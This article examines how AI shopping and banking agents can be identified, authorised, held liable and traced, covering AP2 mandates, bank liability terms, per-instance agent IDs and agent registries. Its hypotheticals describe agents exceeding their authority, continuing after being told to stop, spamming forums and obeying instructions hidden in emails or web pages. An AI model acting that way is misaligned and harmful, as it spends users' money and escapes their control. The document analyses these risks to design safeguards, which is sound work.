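Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. The protocol uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the company that holds Ana's card details. Each mandate has an open form, which sets conditions in advance, and a closed form, which fixes the details.

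For Ana's shoes, the four records might contain the following:

| | Open, before the agent has chosen | Closed, when the agent checks out |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkout mandate** | One pair of running shoes, size 39, within 24 hours | This model, size 39, from this shop, for $95 |
| **Payment mandate** | At most $120, from this card | $95 from this card, for that checkout and no other |

The split helps keep the buyer's budget from the shop. In the grant that South and colleagues describe, the shop sees the $120 limit and might raise its price to match. AP2 puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the shop's payment processor but not directly to the shop.

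What Ana signs depends on whether she is present for the purchase. In PayPal's description of an earlier version of AP2, when the user is present, the shop signs the basket to guarantee that it will supply the goods, and the user then signs to approve it. If Ana is asleep, she has signed only her conditions. In the current version, either the user or the agent can authorize the closed checkout mandate. When the agent does so, the records prove that the purchase met Ana's conditions and that her agent chose it, but not that she saw the shoes.

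Other companies supply parts of the same system. According to theCUBE Research, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol handles verification for merchants. The credit bureau Experian links a verified consumer to the agent acting for them, issues a new token for each transaction, and keeps a registry of agents scored by their behaviour. Losing a single-transaction token is less risky than losing Ana's 24-hour grant, because a thief could use the token for at most one purchase.

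### The same $120, spent twice

A genuine approval can still lead to the wrong payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe several ways this can happen and a system meant to prevent them. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the system, and they argue from how payments work rather than from a count of real attacks. Still, the failures are easy to show with hypothetical examples, and any delegation scheme has to deal with them.

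An order's details may change after the user approves it. Ana approves shoes for delivery to her flat, and someone alters the address before the order reaches the payment system. Blackburn and colleagues propose tying the approval to a digest of the whole transaction, including the payer, payee, destination, amount and currency. Changing the address changes the digest, so the old approval no longer matches. A basic signed request lacks this protection because its signature need not cover the order form.

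An approval can also arrive twice, which engineers call a replay. Suppose the connection drops just after Ana's agent sends the order, so the agent gets no reply and tries again. Both copies contain a valid approval for $95, and if the shop checks only that the approval is genuine, Ana gets two pairs. A thief who copied the message could also resend it on purpose. Blackburn and colleagues use a credential that works for one transaction and expires quickly. The payment system marks it as used in the same step that commits the payment, so the second copy fails. They also tie the credential to a key held by the agent's session, so a stolen copy is useless to anyone without that key.

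Simultaneous orders are harder to spot, because nobody copies or alters anything. Suppose Ana's two helpers send orders of $80 and $70 at the same moment. Two servers check her balance, both see the full $120, and both accept, so Ana has spent $150 under a $120 limit. Every signature is valid, and each order is within the limit on its own. The remedy is to reserve the money before approving the order, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. If the $80 order is processed first, it reduces the balance to $40, and the $70 order fails.

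This works as long as one system keeps the balance. If Ana had allowed her agents to buy from any shop, each shop could reserve money in its own records without knowing what the others had reserved. The wallet or card company is the natural one to keep the balance because it sees all the payments. It then also has a complete list of what her agents buy.

Blackburn and colleagues note that these problems are older than agents. A finance director may release a wire transfer after the company has changed her authority, and two colleagues may approve a payment file that differs from the one the bank receives. Agents make these problems more pressing because they can run in parallel and retry a failed step within a second, even while their user is asleep.

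### Trusted Agent Delegation

A shop may care less about the exact terms of Ana's grant than about telling her apart from other people using the same agent. Trusted Agent Delegation, which Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed on 5 November 2026, focuses on this. According to Biometric Update, the framework's three parts are identity, reputation and accountability.

For identity, it defines four levels, and a site would choose among them according to the risk.

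| Level | What the site receives | What it allows the site to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Judge only the agent |
| Session | A code that links the requests in one session | Stop that session without affecting the agent's other users |
| Account | A lasting identifier from the operator or a third party | Recognise the same user on later visits |
| Unique | An identifier from a third party that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or a proof-of-human credential | Hold one person to account for high-risk actions |

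A shop might ask for nothing while Ana's agent compares shoes, a session code while it fills a basket, and an account identifier when it pays. Few shoe shops would have reason to ask for the fourth level, but a bank might require it for a large transfer.

Websites can use the identifiers to keep track of users' reputations. A shop that has sold to Ana for years could keep trusting her when her visits start to look automated. It could also notice a user who keeps changing identifiers to avoid building a history.

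The accountability part would require operators to act on reports of abuse, much as email providers act on reports of spam. If a bank reported that one of Muse's users was guessing passwords, Meta would have to act against that user. In return, the bank wouldn't have to block Muse for everyone. This duty could be important because Cloudflare expects that malicious users may make AI platforms a significant source of attacks. It would also give a site's complaint more force than an ordinary ban. A mistaken report could leave Ana without her agent on every site, so operators would need to look at the evidence and hear appeals.

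Despite its name, the framework barely covers delegation in the sense that South and colleagues use. An account identifier can show which user an agent placed a disputed order for, but not whether that user allowed it. Cloudflare does want to build on OAuth, among other protocols. But the two companies doubt that narrow permissions will be enough, because agents usually ask for broad ones and consumers may prefer an agent without limits to one that keeps stopping to ask.

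Most of this is still only planned. The companies are still forming a working group and intend to take defined problems to the IETF. Rijo notes that the coalition's members have not been named. Cloudflare plans to require operators to show that they control abusive users before granting them verified status, but it has given no date. Its customers can already try the hashed user ID, but that works on the site's side and needs no promise from the operator.

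Another protocol has spread faster. Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* reports that Meta and the company Sierra released version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) on 13 November. An agent uses Poppy to identify itself to a site and find out what the site allows. Fullstory, which sells website analytics tools, says that Muse looks for Poppy first on every site and that Shopify has switched it on for all its merchants. If so, a large operator and a large shopping platform agreed on how agents should introduce themselves within weeks of Amazon's block, which suggests that operators will identify their agents when enough shops welcome them. The shop would still have to find out what Ana allowed her agent to do.

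### What each identifier gives away

Under each of these schemes, Ana reveals something she might prefer to keep private. This may not trouble her much at a shoe shop, which needs her name and address for delivery anyway. She loses more privacy if her agent gives the same identifier to a newspaper, a medical forum and a dating site.

In the design by South and colleagues, the login provider can learn the most, because it handles the logins at each service and could record everywhere Ana's agents go. Each time the shoe shop checks the status of grant 5519, the provider also learns where the agent is shopping and when.

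OpenID Connect offers a partial remedy by giving Ana a different identifier at each site. Two shops then can't match her by comparing identifiers, but the provider that issued them still can. South and colleagues also discuss verifiable credentials, which Ana's software could store and present without involving the provider each time, showing a shop only the facts it needed. They add that these credentials need more work to match OpenID Connect's existing tools for withdrawal. A shop that checks a credential without contacting anyone can't learn that Ana cancelled the grant at three o'clock.

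A proof-of-personhood credential can show a site that a real person is behind an agent without revealing that the person is Ana. Ideally, each person can enrol only once, because the credential is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. South and colleagues suggest combining it with delegation, so that an online space meant for people could admit agents that each represent a verified person.

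An anonymous rate-limiting token reveals even less. Privacy Pass, a standard for such tokens, lets a browser disguise a token before an issuer signs it, then remove the disguise without invalidating the signature. The issuer can't recognise the token when someone later uses it. By accepting each token only once, a site can limit how much any holder does without knowing who the holder is.

The four kinds of identifier compare roughly as follows.

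| Identifier | What it reveals about Ana | Abuse it can stop | Abuse it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier, the same everywhere | Her visits to different sites, if the sites compare records | A user banned at one site who moves on to the next | A user who can easily get a new identifier |
| Site-specific identifier | That the same customer has come back to this site | Repeated abuse by one user at one site | The same user starting again elsewhere |
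| Proof-of-personhood credential | That a real person is behind the agent, and possibly a lasting code for that person | One person opening hundreds of accounts | A single fraud by a real person, or a person who rents out the credential |
| Anonymous rate-limiting token | That an issuer trusted the holder enough to supply tokens | Floods of requests | A single fraudulent order, or an abuser who stays within the limit |

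If a user sends an agent to guess passwords at a bank, a stable identifier lets the bank ban him and warn other banks, but it would also let the banks share information about Ana. A site-specific identifier lets the bank ban him without learning anything about his visits to other sites. A personhood credential makes it harder for him to return under a new account. If the bank instead required a token for each login attempt and the issuer supplied 20 a day, he could make 20 guesses a day instead of 20,000, but he could return every day and the bank would never know he was the same user.

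A site can't ban someone it can't recognise, so any ban requires some loss of anonymity. But this recognition can usually be limited to one site. Tokens seem enough for reading public pages, and a site-specific identifier seems enough for most purchases. A lasting, universal identifier could be reserved for the rare cases where a site can show that someone banned elsewhere would do serious damage. If Meta supplied the identifiers, however, Ana would have privacy from the shops but not from Meta.

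Tools for Humanity has a commercial interest in this choice because it sells World ID, a proof-of-human credential that would qualify for the framework's highest level. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, argues that AI can fake any signal that originates digitally, including identity documents and selfies. Biometric Update reports that World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. Roughly half of users therefore haven't had the in-person check that, by Sada's argument, is hard to fake.

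The company's product could still be good, and Sada may be right about selfies. But a site that only needs to slow floods of requests doesn't need to know that each visitor is a unique person, and a company that sells such proof has little reason to say so. The framework lets other third parties supply the identifier, and Cloudflare also supports MOLE, an emerging protocol for limiting requests without an identifier for each user.

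Cloudflare argues that acting soon would protect privacy. In PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*, it warns that without a private way to manage automated visitors, sites will demand an account before showing any content. Anonymous tokens could let a newspaper keep offering a few free articles without asking who is reading them.

Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* describes Private Access Control Tokens, a protocol Cloudflare is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Sites that already have good evidence that Ana is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which her browser would use at other sites. The protocol had no release date when Cloudflare announced it. It would still require an identity check, because some site must know Ana well enough to vouch for her.

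Anonymous proof can also exclude people. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Cloudflare post, relays the company's own warning that a system built to prove that someone solved a CAPTCHA could later require proof of an approved Apple or Google device, which would shut out people with older or unusual devices. The same could happen with personhood credentials. Once a bank's customers have them for large transfers, a shop would lose almost nothing by requiring the same credentials for shoe purchases, and anyone who has declined to enrol would have to shop elsewhere.

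Consumers are still cautious about letting AI use their digital identity. Biometric Update cites a survey by the identity company Signicat in which 95% of European financial providers planned to support applications started by authorised agents. Only 15% of the 4,050 consumers surveyed would trust an AI to use their digital identity.

### What Ana signed and what she meant

Suppose Ana is running a road race on Saturday and tells her agent, "Get me running shoes for Saturday's race, under $120." The agent turns this into a grant for one pair of running shoes at up to $120, and she signs it. The agent then buys trail shoes for $118 in a final sale, and they arrive on Monday. The signatures match, the order is within the limit, and the shop has done everything asked of it, but Ana has the wrong kind of shoes, got them too late for the race, and can't return them.

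AP2's documentation promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning proof that a user can't later deny having given. But a signature proves only which conditions Ana accepted, and the race was not among them. She might have noticed the delivery date if she had approved the finished basket herself, but she was using the agent partly so that she wouldn't have to be there.

South and colleagues think plain-language permissions are too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They would have a language model translate Ana's sentence into structured rules, which she would review and correct. For the shoes, the draft rules might require road shoes in size 39, returnable, delivered by Friday, and at most $120 including delivery. Ordinary software could enforce the rules exactly if the shop labelled its products in a form the software could read.

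The translation can also go wrong. Ana may overlook a small error, especially if there are many rules. If the agent asks her to approve every detail, she will start tapping "yes" without reading. Someone who can slip text into the conversation might get the model to write looser rules than she intended, so South and colleagues suggest keeping permissions separate from ordinary chat. They leave testing such translations to future work. A grant that was right on Monday morning is also wrong by the afternoon if the organisers have cancelled the race.

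For these reasons they mainly emphasize limits that don't require anyone to interpret what Ana meant, such as which accounts and sites the agent can reach and how much money it can spend. Even if a malicious web page takes over the model completely, the agent can buy only one pair of shoes, from one shop, before ten o'clock on Tuesday, and Ana can lose no more than $120.

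## The case for holding operators and users responsible

A $120 limit caps the loss from Ana's shoes, but it doesn't determine who bears that loss. People who put legal responsibility first care more about who bears it than about whether websites can recognise agents when they arrive. They think identity matters mainly because it leads to someone who can pay for damage, correct the agent or switch it off.

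*Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares tying an agent to a person with putting licence plates on cars. People don't normally look up the owner of a passing car, but after a crash the plate leads to a person. Similarly, a shop could serve an agent without knowing whose it was, as long as someone could find out later.

The main advantage of holding operators and users responsible, compared with the other approaches, is that it doesn't depend on spotting the agent in time. If Ana's agent damages a site while posing as Chrome, she and its operator can still owe compensation once the facts are known. The agent itself can't owe anything, since it isn't a legal person and has no money. An operator who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes also has a reason to prevent them, even on sites that don't check visitors at all.

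### An identifier for each running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose attaching an ID to an "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would work much like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance and incident records.

They chose this level because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. One user may have given harmful instructions, or a stranger may have hijacked one of the sessions. A complaint against the whole model would also count against its harmless sessions, and a complaint against Ana's account wouldn't show which of her agents had misbehaved.

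In the simplest version, the identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. With invented values, an ID might look like this:

```
Identifier:     shopper-3 : 84f1c0
Operator:       agents.example
System card:    agents.example/shopper-3/card
Incidents:      agents.example/shopper-3/incidents
Created by:     shopper-3 : 84e977
Has created:    none
```

The system card is the developer's description of the system and its test results. The incident link opens a record of past faults, and the last two lines connect agents to the agents they create.

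This scheme suits persistent agents less well than chat sessions. OpenClaw calls its model afresh every half hour, but the memory files carry over. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when a user reloads it, because its earlier incidents still help explain its behaviour. By the same reasoning, Ana's OpenClaw agent should keep one ID for as long as it keeps its memory. She could still escape a bad record by copying the files into a new agent. An operator might catch this by comparing the text that each of her agents receives, but would have to read much of her private material to do so.

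### Who could open the record

The agent would send its ID with each request to a site, and auditors and regulators could get the ID from those sites or from stored records. Sites, auditors and regulators wouldn't all need to see the same information. For example, an operator might show Ana's name only to the authorities.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Chan also led, calls the link to a person "identity binding". Someone checks who Ana is, then ties her identity to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep her name and release it only when necessary, such as for a lawsuit. Until then, the shop might know only that a real person answers for the agent. Internet providers already play a similar role when they give investigators information about a customer.

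In ordinary use, this arrangement reveals less than the delegation tokens that South and colleagues describe, which identify Ana to the shop before she buys anything. Her privacy depends largely on who can make the intermediary release her name, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open. The paper also warns that weaker anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. If a company could get a name merely by alleging harm, it could use the system to unmask a critic.

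A forged ID could also lead investigators to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of forgery. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, which encryption prevents, or invent one in an operator's name, which the operator's signature prevents. An attacker might also copy a genuine ID onto another agent, and to stop this the operator has to tie the ID to what the agent sends. Since any of these protections can fail, Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

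### Reporting an agent that misbehaves

In one hypothetical case, an agent that gathers recommendations for its user across many sites malfunctions and starts posting spam on discussion forums. Each forum blocks the agent and uses its ID to notify the operator. After receiving several complaints about the same instance, the operator investigates and may shut the agent down and tell the user. A ban by a single forum would not have stopped the agent from posting spam on the others.

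In another case, a user deliberately causes harm by telling an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates helper agents, some run by other operators, and the telephone company stores each helper's ID with its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the "created by" links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so in this case the IDs may only save time.

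Both cases rely on someone acting on the reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says that several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but that nothing commits governments or companies to respond to them. Agents could file reports too, for example when another agent sends them malicious text. They could also produce convincing false reports in bulk, so a reporting system would need a way to filter these out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. This is a particular problem for holding operators and users responsible, because identifying them is of little use if nobody follows up complaints.

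### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Disclosure laws address a smaller problem. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who has been told this may still not know which system it is, and so may have nobody to complain to. The duty is also to inform people, which makes sense when an agent writes to a volunteer programmer. But when Ana's agent loads a page of running shoes, only the shop's server is there to receive the notice.

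According to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026), JPMorgan Chase's terms of use go further and require agents to identify themselves, mark their traffic as automated and truthfully answer questions meant to tell them apart from people. These are contract terms, and Ana may not know how her agent answers such questions. Complying also makes an agent easier for Chase to block.

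### One transfer nobody wanted

The banks' new terms show what responsibility can mean in practice. Suppose Ana gives her agent her bank password and asks it to pay a plumber's bill of $480. The agent sends $4,800 to a stranger, who withdraws the money. The agent may have misread the bill, obeyed an instruction that someone hid in an email, or kept using the account even though Ana had told it the day before to stop.

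If Ana banks with Chase, she has already broken the rules by sharing her password. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that the updated agreement took effect on 27 October, though National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027. Under the new terms, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and Chase will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Exame adds that the customer is responsible even when the agent misinterprets her or exceeds its authority. Jamie Dimon told customers in October that "there's a liability transfer." Under these terms, Ana would be responsible for the $4,800 if the agent misread the bill, and probably also if it obeyed the email.

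Wells Fargo tolerates outside agents but reaches much the same result. Under its agreement of 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor what the agents do. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, says more mildly that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's.

The most unusual terms concern cancellation. Realtid's *Bankerna*, drawing on American Banker, reports that a Wells Fargo customer must withdraw the agent's authority in time, keep proof of the withdrawal, and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible until the bank has been told. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

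That is a fair reason to require notice, but proof is harder to provide. Ana may have only a chat message telling the agent to stop. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop and it carries on. The terms seem to leave the loss with a customer who told only the agent.

The banks can reply that the principle is old. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated transactions by a customer's human delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". If Ana had appointed her brother as her delegate and he had sent the $4,800 by mistake, she would have had to recover it from him. The bank couldn't have known what she told him, just as it can't see her instructions to an agent.

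But her brother would have had his own username and password, and Wells Fargo offers tools that could restrict him to viewing balances. An agent using Ana's password has no such limits. The new terms make her as responsible for the agent as for a delegate, without giving her the same means of controlling it. The bank could give her some of that control by offering agents separate logins with spending limits. Until then, National Law Review suggests that banks train staff to record which agent a customer wants to cut off, and be ready to change the customer's credentials on request.

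Other companies have adopted similar terms. According to Realtid, Citi's customers bear the loss even if an outside tool leaks their credentials or is hacked. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. Citi can at least test and repair its own software, but the difference also gives customers a reason to avoid its competitors' agents. Target now classifies purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, so the question of who should bear a loss could also arise with retail purchases.

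### Whether consumer law limits the terms

A bank can't remove a legal protection by contract alone. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal consumer law, which may protect customers against some unauthorised electronic transfers. This protection comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it.

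It may not help Ana much if the agent misread the bill. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that when a consumer supplies credentials so an agent can make payments, the law presumes the transfers are authorised, even if the agent exceeds what she intended. On this reading, the banks' terms mostly restate a rule that already applied. Goodwin mentions two exceptions, which apply if the customer had told the bank that she had withdrawn the agent's authority or if the bank had broken its own security procedures.

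The first exception matters if Ana cancelled the agent. If she told Wells Fargo on Monday and the agent moved the money on Tuesday, she has a good argument that the bank should bear the loss. A court might then have to decide whether the bank could still refuse to repay her because she kept no proof of what she told the agent.

The hidden instruction is harder to classify. Ana gave her password to the agent, not to the stranger who wrote the email. The bank can say that her agent made the transfer, and she can say that a thief made it through her agent. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a similar case that didn't involve an agent. A caller posing as bank staff took control of a Bank of America customer's phone and moved $106,000 out of his accounts. The bank refused his claims, treating the transfers as wires outside the federal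 law that limits consumers' losses. As the title indicates, the ruling could let more victims of online wire fraud use that law. It doesn't settle whether a hijacked agent counts as a thief or as the customer's representative.

An agent can also act without receiving a password if it controls the Chrome browser in which Ana is already signed in. Lawyers could dispute whether she "supplied credentials" by letting it do so. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. Exame points out that Chase's terms state the bank's position, not a court's finding.

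### Dividing the $4,800

Even if the bank owes Ana nothing, she may have a claim against the company that runs her agent. Goodwin regards disputes between users and banks as largely settled and thinks the greater legal risk lies between users and the platforms that start payments for them. Four parties are obvious candidates to bear the loss.

| Who bears the loss | Reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
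| Ana, the user | She chose the agent, gave it access and can withdraw it | She can't inspect or repair the software, and may have been asleep |
| The operator | It can add confirmations, keep logs and learn from errors across all its users | Users may become careless if someone else always pays |
| The model's maker | It can make the model less likely to misread a bill or obey a planted instruction | It may not control the agent's prompt, tools or permissions |
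| The bank | It can hold an unusual transfer and ask Ana to confirm it | It didn't choose the agent, and may respond by blocking all of them |

Whoever bears the loss has the most reason to prevent it. In a hypothetical example, an agent loses $4,800 once in every 10,000 transfers, an average of 48 cents per transfer. The operator could add a confirmation screen that would catch three-quarters of these errors but cost the operator 10 cents per transfer, mostly because some customers find it annoying and leave.

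The screen is worth having because it costs 10 cents per transfer and saves 36. But if Ana bears the losses, the operator pays the 10 cents and saves nothing, so it will add the screen only if enough customers choose their agent for its safety. If the operator bears the losses, the screen cuts its cost per transfer from 48 cents to 22, so it has a reason to add the screen even if no customer asks for it.

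A full refund might make Ana less careful, however, and she could start approving everything without reading the confirmation screen. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses this problem in connection with reversing agents' actions, and suggests that users could pay a premium or bear part of each loss, as they do with insurance. For example, an operator might refund everything above the first $100.

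For an agent like Muse, it seems best to hold the operator responsible first, with a small share for the user. Meta can see patterns in its agent's errors that no customer can see, and it can change the software for everyone. The bank should pay if it ignores a notice of cancellation. The maker of the model could be liable to the operator under their contract, so that Ana wouldn't have to prove which company's component failed. With OpenClaw, Ana is both operator and user (the first two rows of the table), so she bears most of the loss.

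Stopping the money before it disappears would be better still. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Bank of America will keep limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. The bank is asking for human approval of withdrawals, and it wants the companies behind the agents to help ensure that customers can keep track of money an agent has moved. A short delay on large transfers by agents would give Ana time to notice the extra zero, but it would also hold up payments she wanted made immediately.

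### Whom people would blame

Two surveys suggest that the banks' terms clash with what customers expect. In a poll of 2,026 American adults released on 2 November by the fraud prevention company SEON, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud, according to Biometric Update. In Signicat's survey of 4,050 European consumers, 43% said they would blame the AI provider if an application made through an agent failed.

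The two figures can't be compared directly because a failed application is different from fraud. Neither survey asked about a mistaken bank transfer. "The company behind the agent" could also mean Meta, the maker of a model that another company uses, or both. Each sponsor sells products to companies worried about fraud or identity.

It is also unclear how much the respondents knew about agents. In SEON's poll, 68% said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. But according to Realtid, Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali told Wired that her firm's data shows most people don't know what agents are. Some of SEON's respondents may have counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent.

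The surveys are still evidence that many people wouldn't expect to pay for an agent's mistake. If customers don't know that the banks' terms put this risk on them, they can't take precautions against it. National Law Review advises banks to state such terms plainly and show them when a customer is about to connect an agent, for example on a screen in the bank's app.

### An operator nobody can name

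The approach is weakest when nobody can find the operator. Suppose the hidden instruction in Ana's email came from another agent, which sends thousands of forged plumbers' bills. Its anonymous owner runs it on a home computer with an open model that anyone can download. Ana's bank knows which account received the money, but the account holder sold the login, and neither Ana nor the bank can identify the person who set up the agent.

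If that agent used a commercial model, the model's vendor could help trace it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to do this without requiring every agent to register in advance. An investigator places distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the vendor searches its records for the text to find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. For operators who filter or reword what their agents read, the method puts the signal in the meaning of the text, so that removing it also makes the agent worse at its task.

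This method fails when an agent runs on an open model on a private computer, because no vendor receives the text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally. It suggests relying on reports from the people and sites that deal with these agents, but says those reports probably would not contain enough information to identify an anonymous agent's owner. The volunteer whom MJ Rathbun attacked was in a similar position, since only the operator held the agent's records.

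Investigators can still look for the operator by following the agent's email accounts, payments and internet connection. Each step may need a court order, perhaps in another country, and the police are unlikely to spend months on a loss of $4,800. If they trace one such operator in 20, the penalty would have to be about 20 times the harm to cancel out what an operator expects to gain. That would be $96,000, which many people who run agents at home couldn't pay.

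Governments could require operators to register their agents. Within companies, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that each AI identity have a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it, along with records that show any tampering. This could work where an employer can switch off an unregistered agent. It would be harder to enforce on the open internet, where an unregistered agent can look just like a person using Chrome. Registration there would cover honest operators but miss those like the sender of the forged bills.

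For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. This would spare hobbyists a lot of paperwork. But a victim could use an ID to find the person behind an agent only if the service checked identities, and it would then hold a list of private individuals and their agents.

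A registry can also mislead people if its checks are poor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the history of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Registration numbers might similarly give people the most reassurance about agents whose operators have something to hide.

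Duties on hosts and account providers could reach some operators who would never register, because even an agent on a private machine usually needs an email address, a phone number or a way to receive money. Chan and colleagues suggest that a phone company could require an ID before it lets an agent make calls, and that governments could require banks to obtain one for large transactions. Platforms have their own reasons to want such checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetically generated music from fake accounts.

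The main objection is that these providers often can't tell agents from people, so a rule requiring email companies to identify every agent's owner could end up requiring them to identify everyone. If providers were also liable for what agents did, they might close accounts over doubtful complaints, because avoiding a lawsuit would matter more to them than keeping an innocent customer. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in areas such as payments and contacting people, and think sites should still serve agents that have no ID. A site could limit how many requests those agents make.

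Insurance could pay victims when an operator has no money. A law could require operators to buy it before they let an agent handle payments, much as drivers must insure their cars. Exame reports that there is already a business in monitoring agents and insuring against their misbehavior. Insurers could charge less for agents that ask before acting, and they could use logs of rejected actions to estimate how often an agent goes wrong. But they would have little experience on which to base prices, and an agent can change completely when its operator edits a file or switches to another model.

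An anonymous fraudster wouldn't buy insurance. Countries often compensate the victims of uninsured drivers from a fund that other motorists pay for, and a similar fund paid for by agent operators and banks could refund Ana's $4,800. But people who had done nothing wrong would bear the cost, and the agent that sent the forged bills would still be running.

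## The case for agents with identities of their own

Suppose Ana's OpenClaw agent, Pip, has spent a year translating documentation for volunteer software projects. The maintainers send their files to Pip, and most have never heard of Ana. If the maintainers of another project want to know whether Pip's translations are any good, Pip's record with the earlier projects would help them much more than Ana's name.

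Some people therefore want a long-running agent to have its own keys, credentials and reputation, which it can carry from site to site. At the moment Pip's record belongs to an account on one code-hosting site, so if Pip moves to a project hosted elsewhere, it starts there without a record.

The argument is strongest for agents that no single person directs. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) discusses agents that serve a whole team through a shared chat channel, where members may have different permissions. If the agent uses one member's login, the logs attribute everyone's requests to that member. South thinks agents that act on their own need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. The same agent may also act for a person at times, so it would still need delegation credentials for errands such as Ana's shoes. He also warns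 against letting each vendor build its own identity system, because developers would have to repeat integration work and each system would have different security risks.

### One agent's identifier and credential

The usual design combines two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium. A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that an agent's software can create without a company issuing it. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that identifiers from a central issuer, such as email addresses, suit agents poorly because people can copy or retire agents at machine speed across platforms that share no registrar.

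Pip's software first generates a private key and a public key. It then creates an identifier, did:example:pip-7f3a, and publishes a short document under that identifier with the public key and a contact address. Anyone can look up the document, but so far it shows only that somebody has created an identifier and a key.

Ana then issues a credential to that identifier. With invented values, it might read:

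```
Issuer:      did:example:ana-20c9
Subject:     did:example:pip-7f3a
Statement:   Ana owns this agent and answers for its work.
             It may accept translation jobs up to $200.
Valid:       1 November 2026 to 1 May 2027
Status:      entry 812 in the list at status.example
Signature:   made with Ana's private key
```

When Pip offers its services to a new project, the project's software checks three things:

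1. It has Pip prove that it holds its private key. Pip's software signs a random number from the project together with the project's name, and the project checks the signature against the key in Pip's document.
2. It looks up Ana's identifier and uses her public key to check her signature on the credential.
3. It downloads the status list and looks at entry 812 to see whether Ana has revoked the credential.

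If Ana stops trusting Pip, she changes entry 812 to "revoked", and projects that download the list afterwards will reject the credential. If one service keeps the list for thousands of owners, a download doesn't reveal which agent the project is checking.

Pip's identifier still works after revocation. Pip can sign messages and prove that it holds the same key as last year, but it can no longer prove that Ana backs it.

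It is also a slight overstatement to say that Pip holds its own key, because the key is a file on Ana's computer that she can use whenever she likes. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key sent the message, and that could be Ana herself.

### A public registry of agents

A project can't check Pip's credential until it has found Pip. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries where people and agents could find and assess agents they had no prior reason to trust. The registries run on Ethereum and similar blockchains, ledgers that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can remove an entry. Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, said before the launch in January 2026 that Ethereum was in a "unique position" to settle dealings between AIs, according to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI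 agent economy on mainnet this week*.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later text of the specification, describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number in the form of a token that its owner can sell. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, who may be people or other agents.
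- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might redo the job, for example, with a deposit at risk.

The registries can show that a registration file belongs to a particular agent but, as the specification acknowledges, not that the services in the file work or are harmless. The specification also warns that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents, and says that other companies are expected to build systems for working out which reviewers to trust.

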